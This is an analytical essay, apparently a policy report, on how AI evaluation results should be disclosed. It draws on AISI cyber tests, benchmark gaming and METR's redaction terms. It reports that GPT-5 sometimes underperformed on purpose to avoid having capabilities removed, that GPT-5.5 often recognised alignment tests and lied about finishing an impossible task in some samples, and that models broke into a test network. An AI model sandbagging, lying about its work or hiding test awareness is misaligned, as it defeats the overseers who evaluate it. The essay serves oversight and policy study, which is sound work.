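| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78 percent under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours cited in Constantin's headline and cost about $50.

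AISI also published the test conditions, which change what the results mean. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller and simpler than most real ones. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they still had no login details but started roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would. The results are therefore weaker evidence of whether the models can break in from outside, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. It described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models can probably do more than this test could show.

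Publishing these test conditions seems to help defenders much more than attackers. A company with a round-the-clock security team learns that the test had no such team, while an attacker learns mainly that the same model might do worse against a real company.

The cost figure is also more useful to defenders than to attackers. A company may have assumed that only a government would pay for a long, skilled attack on its network, and a median cost of $168 is a good reason to reconsider. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by urging organizations to reassess their defences. A criminal with access to the model without its safeguards could discover the cost by running it for a day or two. The figure might still attract criminals who hadn't thought of trying, so it carries some attention hazard.

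AISI says in its introduction to the results that the models found ways in that nobody had planted, but it doesn't describe them there or in the abstract of its technical paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the paper itself names the network's main defences, the models' exact goal and the nature of the setup error. Much of this concerns a network that exists nowhere else, so it is less dangerous than the same information about a real company's network. Techniques that work against widely used products would be a bigger concern. The passage that Zorz quotes about the models' methods says in general terms that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

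Other gaps come from what AISI didn't test. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. There are also no results with the safeguards on, so readers can't tell how useful the public version would be to a criminal. Those results would probably help defenders, but criminals could also use them to judge whether the safeguards were worth attacking.

### Why a grade is not harmless

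AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety policy. Someone who wants to break into networks could use that rating to choose a model.

Blackwell's result applies to attackers as well as regulators, so an attacker who reads a full report can do at least as well as one who sees only the grade. But an attacker who is only choosing which model to try may need only the grade. Publishing only "Critical" would then withhold the cost and the test conditions from defenders while still giving the attacker the most useful fact.

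A capability grade can also mislead attackers about which model would help them most. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on one of its tests of complete attacks rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for cyber help and Sol refused 59 percent. If both results carried over to real requests, an attacker with a single attempt would succeed about 5 percent of the time with Astra and 11 percent with Sol, the less capable model. This calculation is crude because it combines two unrelated tests, and an attacker who kept trying might well do better with Astra. Still, it suggests that a published refusal rate could be as useful to an attacker as a capability grade. Publishing the rate also gives the developer a reason to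 improve its safeguards.

Publishing nothing about a dangerous model can also help attackers. If an evaluator normally announces results but withholds them for one model, attackers can guess why. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing a format before it sees the results and using it for every model. Attackers could still compare the grades, but no model would stand out because its results were missing.

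### Substitutes for hazardous detail

Besides made-up examples, ISED suggests publishing metadata (facts about the questions) in place of dangerous test questions. Suppose an evaluator has 200 chemistry questions that it can't safely release. It could publish the broad topics, the number of specialists who wrote the questions, how often a second specialist agreed with the answers, and how well human experts scored. It could also write a few harmless questions with the same format and difficulty.

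Readers would then know most of what they need to interpret a score, but they would have to trust the evaluator's choice of examples. The evaluator could let them check that choice by reporting the model's scores on both the real questions and the examples. If the model answered 70 percent of the real questions correctly and 95 percent of the examples, the examples were too easy.

Readers also couldn't look for mistakes in the hidden answers, but an outside reviewer with private access could check 50 questions chosen at random. If none had a wrong answer, readers could be fairly confident that at most about 6 percent of the full set did. The reviewer could publish that figure without revealing any questions.

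Publishing metadata also carries risks. A detailed breakdown of scores by topic could show health agencies where to concentrate their defences, but also show an attacker which steps the model is best at. The evaluator may have to publish scores only for broad topics and give the detailed breakdown to the agencies.

An evaluator that finds a software vulnerability or a method that defeats safeguards can tell the developer privately and publish the details after a fix. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often fix the problem for every user at once. If the same method might work on other developers' models, the evaluator should also warn those developers before publishing.

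Delaying publication works much less well for models whose weights are public. People who have downloaded the weights can keep using the old version whatever the developer does, and they may be able to remove its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues note that releasing weights is often irreversible, which makes careful reporting especially important for these models. An evaluator who finds a dangerous capability before the release can still persuade the developer to withhold the weights. After the release, a delay only gives other people time to prepare, for example by repairing software that the model can attack.

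Publishing a way around an open-weight model's safeguards does less harm if attackers can simply remove them. Revealing that the model has a dangerous capability may do more harm, because the developer can't restrict access to it or watch for misuse.

Reporting a risk privately to the developer achieves little if the developer ignores the report. Software researchers have faced this problem for decades and have better evidence on what happens when they publish.

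### What happened when researchers disclosed software flaws

Publicly disclosing a software flaw makes companies fix it faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang compared how quickly companies released patches before and after disclosure. They found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

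Published detail can also bring attacks forward. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared security flaws that researchers disclosed immediately and in full with flaws they disclosed in a more limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws spread sooner and reached more targets, although the total volume of attacks was about the same.

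Disclosing a flaw can speed up both repairs and attacks, and whether it helps depends on which speeds up more. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance of fixing a flaw on any given day, so that a fix takes 100 days on average. If disclosure raises the chance to 2.5 percent, the average wait falls to 40 days. Disclosure then reduces the average number of attacks before the fix only if it makes daily attacks less than 2.5 times as common.

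In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş studied 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Many of the later attacks probably hit computers whose owners had not installed an available patch, so the increase doesn't settle how much disclosure helps attackers. The attacks before disclosure had lasted 312 days on average, so secrecy had not kept people safe.

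A private warning with a deadline, like the PCAOB's 12-month rule, seems better than immediate publication or indefinite secrecy, because attackers learn nothing new before the deadline. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally uses the common 90-day deadline. It reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix flaws in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, though the deadline may not be the only reason.

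Releasing a fix can also help attackers. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, while patching a flaw that was already public reduced them. One likely explanation for the spike is that the patch showed attackers where the flaw was before many users had installed it. A developer that repairs a model on its own servers largely avoids this problem, because users have nothing to install and attackers can't inspect the change. But if an AI model finds a flaw in ordinary software, the evaluator may need to wait until most users have updated before publishing details.

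### Why defenders may need the detail

The best argument for publishing hazardous detail is that secrecy often harms defenders more than attackers. An attacker can experiment with a model until something works, but a hospital has no staff to run such experiments and, if evaluators withhold their findings, may have no other way to learn which defences fail. The hospital can learn from a grade of "Critical" that it should worry, but not whether to spend its limited budget on monitoring, faster updates or new equipment.

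Some threats have too many potential victims to warn privately. An evaluator can tell one developer about a flaw in confidence, but a warning to ten thousand hospitals would soon reach attackers. At that scale, the evaluator has little choice but to decide which details are safe to make public.

Secrecy also protects nobody if attackers find the same thing themselves. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that outsiders rediscovered only about 5.7 percent of a set of secret software flaws within a year. That low rate supports secrecy, but it comes from a time when people did most of the searching. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs, so anyone with a similar model that lacks safeguards could probably do the same. A model's discoveries in an evaluation may therefore stay secret for much less time than a human expert's.

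Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle in 1883 that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A safeguard that fails once someone describes it was never very strong, and outside researchers can help replace it only if they know why it failed. McCaslin and colleagues write that detailed reports also help governments avoid both too much caution and too little, and give others time to develop defences.

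These arguments are strongest for cyberattacks. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that disclosure often favours defenders in software because an effective fix is usually possible, but that this may not hold for other misuses of AI. No one can protect a whole population against a new pathogen as quickly as they can patch software. Vaccine developers, health agencies and DNA synthesis companies do need to know how a model might help an attacker, but there are few enough of them for an evaluator to tell them privately. The case for publishing methods is therefore weak for biological and chemical weapons, but the case for publishing scores, test conditions and metadata is still good.

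Almost all of this is inferred from software and from general reasoning. There seems to be no published study of whether attackers use AI evaluation reports, or whether withholding a detail has ever prevented an attack. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because criminals rarely say where they got an idea. Developers could learn more by checking their own records for how often users try a particular way around the safeguards before and after an evaluator publishes it. Evaluators could also randomize the publication dates for methods that the developer has already blocked, which would help separate the effect of the report from a general rise in attacks.

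## How each format can be gamed

Developers can use published detail to make their next models safer, or just to make them score better on the same test. Publishing only a grade doesn't prevent this, because developers can aim for the grade too. The model and the evaluator can also distort a result, whatever the format.

### Just inside the line

When evaluators publish only a grade, a developer can improve its result only with changes that cross a boundary, however small they are. In the invented test of practice break-ins, a developer whose model would solve 41 of the 50 tasks could train it to refuse two of them. The grade would drop from "high" to "moderate", but the model would be almost as useful to attackers as before. A developer whose model would solve 48 would get no credit for removing a few abilities, so the developer might leave them in.

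Economists use the term "bunching" for a cluster of results on the favourable side of a threshold. For example, the US tax on cars with high fuel consumption rises in steps, and James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found in 2012 that carmakers adjusted their cars' ratings to fall just on the lower-tax side of a step. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of AI danger thresholds, and with so few frontier models it would be hard to tell bunching from chance.

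Luck can also move a model across the line. Suppose the invented model's true success rate is 82 percent. On a fresh set of 50 tasks, it has about a 28 percent chance of solving fewer than 40. If three evaluators each test it on their own tasks, at least one will grade it "moderate" about 63 percent of the time, and the developer can publicize that grade. This is the AI version of ratings shopping, and it works even if all three evaluators are honest, though the developer's chances are better if one is lenient.

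A pass/fail result is harder to game when one success in many attempts counts as a pass. In the simulated networks that OpenAI used to test GPT-5.5, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time passes 56 percent of the time. To cut the chance of a pass to 10 percent, a developer would have to reduce the success rate to about 0.7 percent, which would make the model much less useful to an attacker. But readers who see only "pass" can't distinguish a model that succeeded once from one that succeeded 16 times.

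### Training on the test

When an evaluator publishes its questions, copies spread online and can end up in the training data of later models, even if nobody means to cheat. Some evaluators add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers filter out the test and helps outsiders detect whether a model has seen it. ISED warns that public material is still difficult to keep out of training data. A developer can also generate new questions that resemble the published ones and train on those, which the canary string won't reveal.

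Contamination usually raises scores, which makes a model look more dangerous on a dangerous-capability test, so developers have little reason to want it there. They may be more tempted to train on published tests of refusals or alignment, where a higher score makes the model look safer. For example, a model trained on 300 published requests for help with weapons might refuse 99 percent of them but only 70 percent of new requests.

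In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of training can help. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks.

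LMArena, which runs the Arena, objected to this experiment in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argues that because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, the result isn't evidence about the Arena, where people keep asking new questions. That's a fair defence of the Arena, but many AI safety tests are also fixed sets of questions, so they may be as vulnerable as ArenaHard.

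### Twenty-seven versions of one model

*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly criticizes selective reporting. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for the developer Cohere, found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately on the Arena and publish only the best score. From January to March 2025, they found 10 private versions from Google, none from academic labs, and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4.

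Each version's score reflects its quality and luck in the voting, so the highest score is probably too high. For example, if a developer tested 27 identical versions and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

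LMArena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. That is correct, but a developer that can choose the higher score still gets a better ranking from that noise.

The two sides also disagree about how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena says the simulated results depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks as new users vote. On the Arena's scale, a model with an 11-point lead should win about 52 percent of votes against its rival, and one with a 100-point lead about 64 percent.

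LMArena's estimate seems more credible as a measure of luck. But new votes won't remove the advantage of choosing the version Arena users like best. LMArena sees this as a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. However, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may become overfitted to the formats and subjects that are popular on the Arena.

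In a safety evaluation, a developer could use private testing to find the version of its model that looks safest. The evaluator would then have to check that the developer released that version. Singh and colleagues say the Arena offered no guarantee that the model on its leaderboard matched the one available to the public.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on LMArena's chatbot rankings, recommends publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena said any developer could test as many versions as its system had room for. If more than 10 versions had been in testing at once, though, it planned to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. In safety testing, a developer that had to publish every bad result might avoid outside tests until it was too late to fix much. An evaluator could instead publish the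 number of versions it tested and the range of their results.

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

A developer can also improve its results by changing which cases count. The best-studied example comes from American heart surgery. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass operations in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can notice warning signs that the databases don't record.

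Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 1 percent die, and 20 sicker patients, of whom 10 percent die. The overall death rate is 2.8 percent. The surgeon then turns away 10 of the sicker patients, 20 percent of whom die without surgery. If the risk adjustment misses what made those patients sicker, the surgeon's published death rate falls to 2.0 percent, while deaths among the original 100 patients rise from 2.8 to 3.8 on average.

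*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this pattern in the records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. It compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. It also tracked everyone admitted with a heart attack, because hospitals have little control over who arrives with one but can choose whom to operate on.

Bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 percent less ill relative to those elsewhere, measured by how much hospital care they had needed the year before. Heart attack patients showed no such change. The number of bypass operations rose, but only among healthier patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4 percent. Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by about 4 percent.

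The report cards did some good, since more of the sickest heart attack patients ended up at teaching hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards made patients and society worse off, at least in the short run. In a survey they cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Earlier studies had credited New York's cards with a dramatic improvement in care, but those studies covered only people who had surgery, and surgeons could choose whom to operate on.

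Showing the results only to hospitals might have prevented some of this harm, but it would probably also have led to less improvement in care. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) reviews research in which both patient selection and quality improvements appeared when report cards were public. Layered disclosure could have the same drawback in AI, because a developer under less public pressure has less reason to game a test but also less reason to make its model safer.

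If an evaluator publishes only how often a model refuses dangerous biology questions, a developer can improve the figure by making the model refuse almost any question about viruses, including a doctor's. This is similar to a surgeon improving their success rate by avoiding sick patients. The evaluator could expose this by also publishing how often the model refuses harmless questions. A developer could also submit a weaker model for testing and keep its strongest for internal use, so readers need to know which models the evaluator never saw.

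### Publishing the Federal Reserve's models

The US Federal Reserve tests large banks every year by estimating how much each would lose in an imaginary recession. The results help determine how much capital a bank must hold. If the Fed's models underestimate the losses on one type of loan, banks that can read the models can make more of those loans without holding enough capital against them. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) explains that the Fed gave only a broad description of its models until 2018. It revealed more from 2019, but not everything.

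*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that secrecy can make banks too cautious. A bank that can't predict how the regulator will judge a loan may refuse to make it, even if the loan would benefit society. Suppose a bank would gain $2 million from making some socially useful loans if it passed the test but lose $6 million if it failed. With a 50 percent chance of failing, it would lose $2 million on average, so it won't lend. If the regulator makes the test easier and the chance of failing drops to 20 percent, the bank would gain $0.4 million on average, so it will lend. But an easier test also lets more weak banks pass. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can still be worthwhile even when the regulator can adjust the test's difficulty, for example if a capital shortage would do little damage.

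In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its stress test models and scenarios and take public comments on them (*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, Federal Reserve, 2025). Banking groups had sued for more openness. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained of "limited transparency" and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Barr was the only governor to vote against the plan. He expected banks to game the tests and warned of "illusory comfort" (*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, 2025). He had argued earlier that banks would arrange their balance sheets to pass the published scenarios instead of preparing for a wide range of dangers (*Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*, American Banker).

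The Fed adopted the plan on 30 September 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the vote was 6–1 and that the rules invite comments every year and average each bank's results over two years. Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that the rules closely follow the proposal and that averaging starts in 2028. The Fed expects the rules to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Barr dissented again. It's too early to know who was right, but researchers could check whether banks move towards the assets that the published models treat most leniently.

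AI evaluators face a similar choice, but a developer can train a model on leaked questions much faster than a bank can rebuild its balance sheet. Too much secrecy could do harm in AI too, because a developer that doesn't know which cyber skills an evaluator considers dangerous might remove some that defenders need. An evaluator can reduce both problems by publishing its thresholds and the kinds of ability it tests, but not the questions.

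### Why GPT-5.5's near-perfect score was hard to read

A model can distort a test without its developer's help. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid having its capabilities removed. Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 for the same behaviour by giving it a reason to do badly.

Besides its two perfect scores, GPT-5.5 scored 99.6 percent on a third test, even though that test gave it a reason to score below 50 percent. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was its first model to show no deliberate underperformance on any of Apollo's tests of this kind. But on the third test, 52 percent of samples showed signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with none when it had no reason to do badly. In some samples, it called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval".

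| Format | What readers would learn | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Apollo found no evidence of substantially higher risk than from comparable models | How well the model did, and that it often recognised the test |
| Score | The model scored 99.6 percent when it had a reason to do badly | That it often recognised the test |
| Full report | The score, the 52 percent, and the comparison with no such signs | Whether recognising the test changed its behaviour |

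The grade in the table is close to what Apollo published on its website. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* sums up its findings on each model in a sentence or two. The summary for GPT-5.5 omits both the 52 percent figure and a test in which the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4. The summary covers Apollo's whole evaluation, so it isn't wrong, but readers couldn't guess either result from it.

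Readers with both the score and the 52 percent figure can work out the highest possible error rate in the samples where GPT-5.5 gave no clear sign of recognising the test. If each sample contains one answer, 0.4 percent of the answers were wrong. Even if all the wrong answers came from the 48 percent of samples without clear signs of recognition, the error rate in those samples was only about 0.8 percent. That's fairly reassuring, unless GPT-5.5 also recognised the test in those samples without showing it.

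Forkast quotes Apollo's warning about GPT-5.6 Sol that lower visible awareness "is not an unambiguous improvement on its own", because the model might be less aware or might only be showing it less. Forkast concludes that Sol had learned to hide its awareness, but Apollo's warning doesn't establish that.

Sometimes an evaluator should report that it could not judge a model. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a decision that *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* attributes to the model's strong awareness of being tested. An evaluator that uses grades should therefore include one for "unable to judge", or it may pass a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test.

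Full reports could make the problem worse if later models train on the published transcripts and learn what tests look like. The EU's Code of Practice requires testing methods that minimize the risk of deliberate underperformance, and Apollo Research (2026) notes that it also calls for safety margins to allow for uncertain results. A margin helps if a model hides a little of its ability, but it's much less useful if the model behaves well in every test and badly elsewhere.

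### Evaluators who want to be invited back

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may soften its findings, and METR has acknowledged feeling some pressure to do so. Grades are easy to soften. In the invented test, the evaluator could dismiss 3 of the 41 successes as flukes and publish "moderate" instead of "high", and outsiders couldn't tell this from an honest judgement.

In a full report, the evaluator would have to explain why it excluded those three successes, and experts could judge its reasons. It could leave the three runs out of the report, but the developer's employees or a second evaluator with the same access might reveal the omission. Omitting evidence is also harder to excuse than a generous judgement. An evaluator that cares about its reputation therefore has less to gain from softening a verdict if it must also publish the evidence.

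Chatbot Arena shows how outsiders can use published evidence to check an evaluator. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* notes that the critics relied partly on data the Arena had released. Singh and colleagues used about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models to users, although it listed only 47 as retired. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller developer, was 3.3 percent. They suggest that some of these problems grew out of a series of concessions to large companies.

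LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said it shows the best models more often to improve the site for users, and said its critics had badly undercounted open models by leaving out some well-known ones. It also promised to mark retired models clearly. Readers can weigh these arguments because both sides cite figures. If LMArena had published only a ranking, outsiders would have found it much harder to notice the missing models.

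But the published data didn't reveal the private versions, which the researchers found by collecting extra data from the site themselves. An evaluator that faces this kind of criticism may also publish less next time, unless its funders or the law require it to keep publishing as much.

### Hidden questions and public methods

The usual defence against contamination is a held-out test, a set of questions that the evaluator never publishes. ISED suggests comparing a model's results on the hidden and public questions. Suppose an evaluator randomly divides 300 questions into 200 public and 100 hidden ones, and a model gets 90 percent of the public ones right but only 75 percent of the hidden ones. The true gap is probably between 6 and 24 points, so the result is good evidence of contamination. With only 20 hidden questions, a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance.

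Hidden questions can still leak during the test itself. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who run their own models for the Arena receive every question users put to those models. Developers also receive an evaluator's secret questions if the model being tested runs on their servers. The evaluator can ask the developer not to keep the questions, or run the model on separate computers, but some developers won't let their most valuable models be run elsewhere.

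Rotating questions limits the damage from leaks. An evaluator might replace a third of its questions every year and test a few older models on the new ones to keep scores comparable. This is practical for short questions but not for something like Zero Energy, the simulated network that took the UK AI Security Institute five months to build.

Readers also need some assurance that the hidden questions are sound. If the evaluator chooses which examples to publish, it may choose the best ones, so a random sample is more convincing. Before the test, the evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of the full set, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. It could then use public lottery numbers to choose 20 of 200 questions for release. But if 10 of the 200 were faulty, the sample would contain none of them about a third of the time. The evaluator would also have to replace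 the published questions before the next test.

An evaluator can publish its methods in full while keeping the questions secret. Other researchers can then write their own questions, and if they get similar results, readers can rely less on the original evaluator. A developer that trains its model for the published method may make the model safer, as long as the training covers the whole problem and not just one style of question.

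This works less well for alignment tests, because a published description of the scenario may be enough for a later model to recognise it. An evaluator could describe such a test only in general terms while still using it, and publish the details after replacing it.

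## Who decides what is withheld as a trade secret

Evaluators withhold test questions to protect their tests, but many other gaps in a published evaluation exist because the developer asked for them. Developers usually say the withheld material is a trade secret. Under American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A company can show a trade secret to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement without losing legal protection, but publishing it ends that protection permanently. A developer may therefore give an evaluator generous access but strictly limit what can be published.

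Some facts are both valuable to rivals and embarrassing to the developer, so it matters what the developer may remove and what the evaluator may say about the removal. METR worked under several arrangements in 2026.

### Four sets of terms

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR wrote separate private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies couldn't veto the public report and "had no editorial control", according to METR's announcement, as reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

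A company could leave METR's project silently until it had approved some information for release, so readers know that four companies stayed but not whether any others started and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text. It was reluctant to contest redactions, partly because it needs good relations with the companies, a relationship that a commenter on the report's Substack page said matters more to the evaluator than the evaluation does to the company.

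OpenAI had more control over METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, because its communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it says the review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, though it defended the arrangement as a useful way to develop third-party testing before a formal system exists.

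In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR signed off on the final text. In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so.

| METR publication | What the developer could do | What METR told readers about it |
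|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Approve or withhold its own non-public information, or leave silently | Whether there were redactions that METR considered important to its conclusions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Approve the whole text | That OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Review and edit the summary | That Anthropic had this opportunity |
| Assessment of Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, with a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss |

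The right to edit is probably worse for readers than the right to redact, even if the developer makes few edits, because readers can see that a marked redaction has removed something but can't tell which sentences were edited. METR could have refused to sign a summary it thought misleading, but readers can't compare its draft with the final version.

A developer can also make an evaluation look more reassuring through the text around it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. The sentence doesn't name the testers. If Anthropic meant METR, readers needed to know that METR's work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR stated this in its own summary.

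The terms did not improve steadily over the year. On 9 November, four days after the assessment of Anthropic, METR published a summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic had again been able to edit. The summary's observations dated from 23 September, so METR referred readers to the assessment for a more recent and better-informed view.

### Anthropic's October policy

On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms that seemed to limit its own powers more. According to Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the company gave up any veto over METR's publications. It could demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR could publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thought they were justified, without revealing the redacted material.

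The November assessment appeared three weeks later, but its terms let Anthropic redact "any non-public information", a broad category. METR had started work in August, so the two organizations may have agreed on those terms before the new policy existed. Even redactions limited to the October categories could remove a lot, since an evaluator may need information about a model's architecture to explain why progress has sped up.

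Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. That is a goal for access, and Anthropic could fully achieve it while the public learned little. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside large banks, but the comparison is incomplete because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reports that critics pointed to conflicts of interest in the auditing industry and called for stronger government regulation.

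### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The assessment drew on unusually good access. METR worked from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 weeks of one person's time. The team held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including staff numbers and the use of AI.

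Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. For this assessment, it neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. One useful piece of data was the date each model became available to most employees. Outsiders usually see only a model's public release, but a company can start using a model to build the next one long before that, and it may never release the model.

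The main conclusion, that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), had the support of most of the METR team and applied to well-specified tasks. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's estimates from this index varied with the method:

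| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger.

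METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but it was very unsure. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR was right to give these polls little weight, since an experiment that takes minutes to write may still have to wait days for a training run.

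METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was free to share only its "highest-level conclusions". It listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. For example, Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. The public therefore has to take this finding on trust, though it matters at least as much as the current speed of progress because it bears on what happens next.

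A reader can still cautiously guess that the redacted evidence didn't point strongly towards slower progress. The benchmark analyses went as low as 1.1, but METR treated 1.3 as near the bottom of the plausible range. It also kept to "about twice" despite getting 1.4 when it included all developers. Mowshowitz goes further and thinks METR was hinting at a stronger case than it was allowed to make.

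### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic said in its August public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported to investors that the company did not believe its work was moving twice as fast.

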